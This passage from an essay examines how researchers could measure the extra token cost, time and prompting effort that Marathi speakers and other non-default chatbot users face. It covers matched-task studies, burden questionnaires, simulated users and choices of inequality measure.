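| With one more turn | 1,310 | 1,092 | 1.42 | 4.4 |

The extra content barely changes the bill, because it adds only input tokens, which are cheap. The extra turn more than doubles the bill. Multiplying the three factors (1.82 × 1.4 × 2) overstates the total increase, at 5.1, because the longer question doesn't make the answer longer. Input tokens rise thirteenfold and output tokens 3.6-fold.

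Input rises so much because a model doesn't remember the first turn. The software sends the whole conversation again, so the second request contains the first question, the first answer and the new message, about 1,056 tokens in all. If every message and every answer keeps the same length,

input tokens in turn *t* = *t* × message length + (*t* − 1) × answer length.

By the tenth turn, the Marathi speaker's request has about 7,460 input tokens, and the turn costs 2.4 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for the first. If the seller charges half price for repeated input, the tenth turn costs 1.5 cents. A user who notices late in a conversation that the model has assumed the wrong country therefore pays more to correct it than one who notices at once.

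Time matters more than tokens here. Suppose both people type 40 words a minute, read 240 words a minute, and spend a minute checking each answer. The model takes half a second to start responding and then writes 50 tokens a second.

| Minutes spent | English speaker | Marathi speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Waiting | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.1 | 10.0 |

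Without the extra turn, the Marathi speaker would need about five minutes. At a wage of 100 rupees an hour, the six extra minutes are worth about ten rupees, while the extra tokens cost about one rupee. The result depends heavily on the extra turn and the 40%, and nobody has measured either for Marathi speakers.

### A study with matched tasks

To measure the extra token costs and prompting effort, researchers could recruit Americans who write in English and Indians who speak both English and Marathi. Participants would write their own prompts to reach given goals, such as finding out when their tax return is due or writing to their boss to ask for leave. Some tasks should have the same answer everywhere, such as explaining a statistical term, so that the participant's country can't affect the result.

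The Indian participants would do some tasks in each language, with the language chosen at random. Comparing their results in the two languages would show how much the language adds to the burden. Comparing their English results with the Americans' would show how much the country adds, though the groups might also differ in how much practice they have with chatbots. The software would log tokens, turns and time, including time spent checking answers elsewhere.

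Native speakers from each participant's own country would then judge the answers without knowing who produced them or how long they took. A rating scale could bias this step. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If an answer had to score four out of five to count, Japanese users would seem to need more effort to get answers of the same quality.

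Concrete yes-or-no questions, such as whether the date is right or whether the writer could send the email unchanged, would reduce the problem. All the judges could also rate one shared set of answers to the universal tasks, which would show whether one panel is stricter than another. This check wouldn't work for answers that depend on local custom, because the panels ought to disagree about those.

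Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who never get a usable answer. Suppose 100 people in each group try a task:

| | Default group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 95, after 4 minutes each | 60, after 5 minutes each |
| Give up | 5, after 3 minutes each | 40, after 3 minutes each |
| Average time, successes only | 4.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| All time spent ÷ successes | 4.2 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

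The burden ratio is 1.25 if the researchers drop the failures and about 1.7 if they count them. Dropping failures hides part of the burden, and research on disability has the same weakness. *Estimating the magnitude and scope of disability-related direct costs* warns that the standard-of-living method misses households' unmet needs, so it probably underestimates the true cost.

The last row of the table is the cost per solved task again, but measured in minutes. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) notes that this cost is infinite when a model never succeeds. The paper avoids the problem by including a human expert among the options, so a correct answer never costs more than hiring the expert. A chatbot user's alternative may be a colleague, a library or, for the kindergarten teacher in Xiao and colleagues' interviews, the village elders. For someone who gives up on the chatbot,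 the measure should therefore include both the time they spent with it and the time the alternative takes.

People learn from a bad answer or lose patience, so the assumption that every retry is equally likely to succeed fits them even less well than it fits software. It would be safer to also publish the share of each group that has a usable answer after one, five and ten minutes. If each person did one task, the study would need about 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%.

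*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each carried out four retail tasks, such as changing an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o. The team scored every conversation by whether the agent had made the right changes and given the necessary information, so the results include failures. But everyone wrote in English, and the instructions told participants what to ask for, so the study can't show how much context people would have had to come up with on their own.

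### Questionnaires

A questionnaire is cheaper than such a study and can capture frustration that a log doesn't record. Suh (2019), in *Supporting Long-Term Health Monitoring by Reducing User Burden and Enhancing User Benefit*, describes the User Burden Scale, a questionnaire developed with three collaborators. Users take two or three minutes to rate 20 statements about a system from 0 to 4. The statements cover difficulty of use, physical discomfort, time and social life, mental and emotional strain, privacy, and money.

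Suh tested the scale on 375 online workers in the United States. Each rated one system they still used and one they had abandoned. The abandoned systems averaged 15.4 points out of 80 and the others 11.2, so higher scores were associated with quitting. The four statements about difficulty best distinguished the two groups, averaging 3.8 out of 16 for abandoned systems and 1.2 for the others.

The scale fits the burden on chatbot users less well than its name suggests. Its statements about time mostly concern overuse, such as "I use [X] more often than I should." People scored higher on these statements for systems they still used than for ones they had given up, so a high score can mean that someone likes a system too much. A draft also included the statement that a system "is not appropriate for my cultural background". In a test on 274 people, answers to this statement clustered with answers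 about physical discomfort, and Suh left it out of the final scale. Few people who rate Facebook or Netflix in their own country have reason to agree with it, so the test is weak evidence of whether it would matter to chatbot users elsewhere.

Oyemike and colleagues also object that the scale leaves out cultural misfit, checking answers and trouble with prompts, but their own survey doesn't measure time or mental effort either. The four statements on difficulty could still be useful alongside logs. Researchers would need to translate them, add statements about context and checking, and test the result in each country, which Suh also recommends.

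### Simulated users

Simulation would be faster still. In *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini plays users from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian countries and regions and asks 18 models for help. Each user has needs that the tested model can't see at the start. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel room for a wedding tea ceremony, but he doesn't mention the incense, which raises a fire-safety problem, until his third message. GPT-5 mini also judges each conversation, using the hidden details.

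The best model, GPT-5 mini itself, averaged 4.28 out of 5. Its averages for the best-served and worst-served groups differed by 0.165 points, with lower scores for Tamil Hindu and Indian Muslim users in Southeast Asia, among others. These gaps are small, and they measure quality, not effort. The comparison also includes no American or British users.

Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations. The judge, GPT-5 mini, gave scores within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time, slightly better than two people agreed with each other. But one point is a lot on a five-point scale, and far more than the gaps between groups. The raters also scored only conversations in which the assistant had been given the hidden details, so they didn't check the judge on the ordinary conversations that produced the model scores.

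The system could measure part of the burden with little extra work. It splits each conversation into three to five stages, and the simulated user moves to the next stage once the model has met or failed the current goal or the conversation has reached a limit. If the team added a default group for comparison, counting the turns per stage would show which users need more.

But simulated users may not behave like real ones. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same retail tasks with real people and with GPT-4o as the customer. Simulated customers never completed the hardest tasks in five attempts, while real Americans completed 31% of them. On tasks that simulated customers completed 60% of the time, real Americans completed 39%. The mismatch was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English, and among people under 35 it was equally large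 for Indians. Simulation is therefore least reliable for some of the users whose burden researchers most want to measure. It could still help researchers choose tasks and catch obvious failures before they recruit people.

Oh and colleagues want researchers to start from real conversations instead. They use the term "cultural prompt engineering tax" for the extra work users do, such as having to tell a model which language to answer in. They propose collecting data on how people from different backgrounds take turns, make requests and repair misunderstandings, and studying how their expectations affect what they consider a good answer. Researchers would then build measures of how well models adapt.

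This is a position paper, so it contains no formula or measurements. Counting repairs would fit easily into the study above, but expectations are harder to count. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who felt a bit offended when ChatGPT suddenly dropped the polite form of speech. That answer may have contained the right information and needed no extra tokens, so the study would capture the burden only if its quality standard included tone.

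### Choices that change the verdict

Even with perfect data, the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Dividing by a tokenizer's own English count makes the gap look smaller for Claude, as it did for Sarvam-1, because the tokenizer of Claude 4.7 and 4.8 averages only 3.1 characters per English token, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 for the others in *M-GATE*. A company could even improve its burden ratio by making its product worse for the default user, so researchers should publish each group's own burden beside the comparison.

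The gap can also appear to widen when both users are better off. Suppose a new model cuts the English speaker's time from four minutes to one and the Marathi speaker's from ten to four. The difference falls from six minutes to three, but the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4. In health research, reviews usually recommend reporting both figures, though many studies give only the ratio, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*.

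The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition* compared 12 ways of measuring trends in 59 countries and got very similar results. The choice is more likely to matter for chatbots, because their prices and speed can change severalfold within a year or two.

Affordability needs a separate figure, because incomes differ even if the model serves everyone equally well. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription takes 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly income but 10% of a $200 one. Local wages also distort the value of time. Six minutes are worth ten rupees to someone who earns 100 rupees an hour, but $3 to an American who earns $30, so a total in money would make the American's lost time look far more serious. It is better to convert the money into working time. The Marathi speaker's extra tokens, which cost about one rupee, then come to 37 seconds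 of work, and the whole extra burden is about six and a half minutes.

Measuring the whole burden also requires a way to combine groups. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* distinguishes measures that weight each group by its size from those that count all groups equally. Suppose that of every 100 users of a service in India, 80 write Hindi, 13 Marathi, six Odia and one Santali. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium averages 1.9 across users and 5.5 across the four languages, and is 13.7 for the worst-off language.

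The average per user is right for estimating a company's total bill. As a test of fairness, it has the same flaw as the pooled reward in the example of the hundred users, because a small group can carry a heavy burden without changing the average much. Tan and colleagues weight their 58 groups equally so that minorities count for more, but they leave open whether this is better than weighting by population. Publishing the figure for every group lets readers see the worst case and choose their own weights.

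Even national groups can be too broad. Among participants under 35 in Seshadri and colleagues' study, white speakers of standard American English succeeded in 49.2% of tasks and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in 41.0%. The average of these two groups, 45.1%, is close to the 46.2% for Indians, so comparing only by country would miss the gap between the American groups. Across all ages, that gap was 11 points and statistically significant, while the differences between countries were not significant.

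The gap was widest among people over 55, at 19 points, but the team could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. A sample that mirrors the population will usually contain too few people from small groups, so researchers have to recruit more of them. They also need judges from those groups. Wedding advice that satisfies a panel of mostly Hindu Marathi speakers may be useless to a Marathi-speaking Muslim, and the researchers would still count it as a success.
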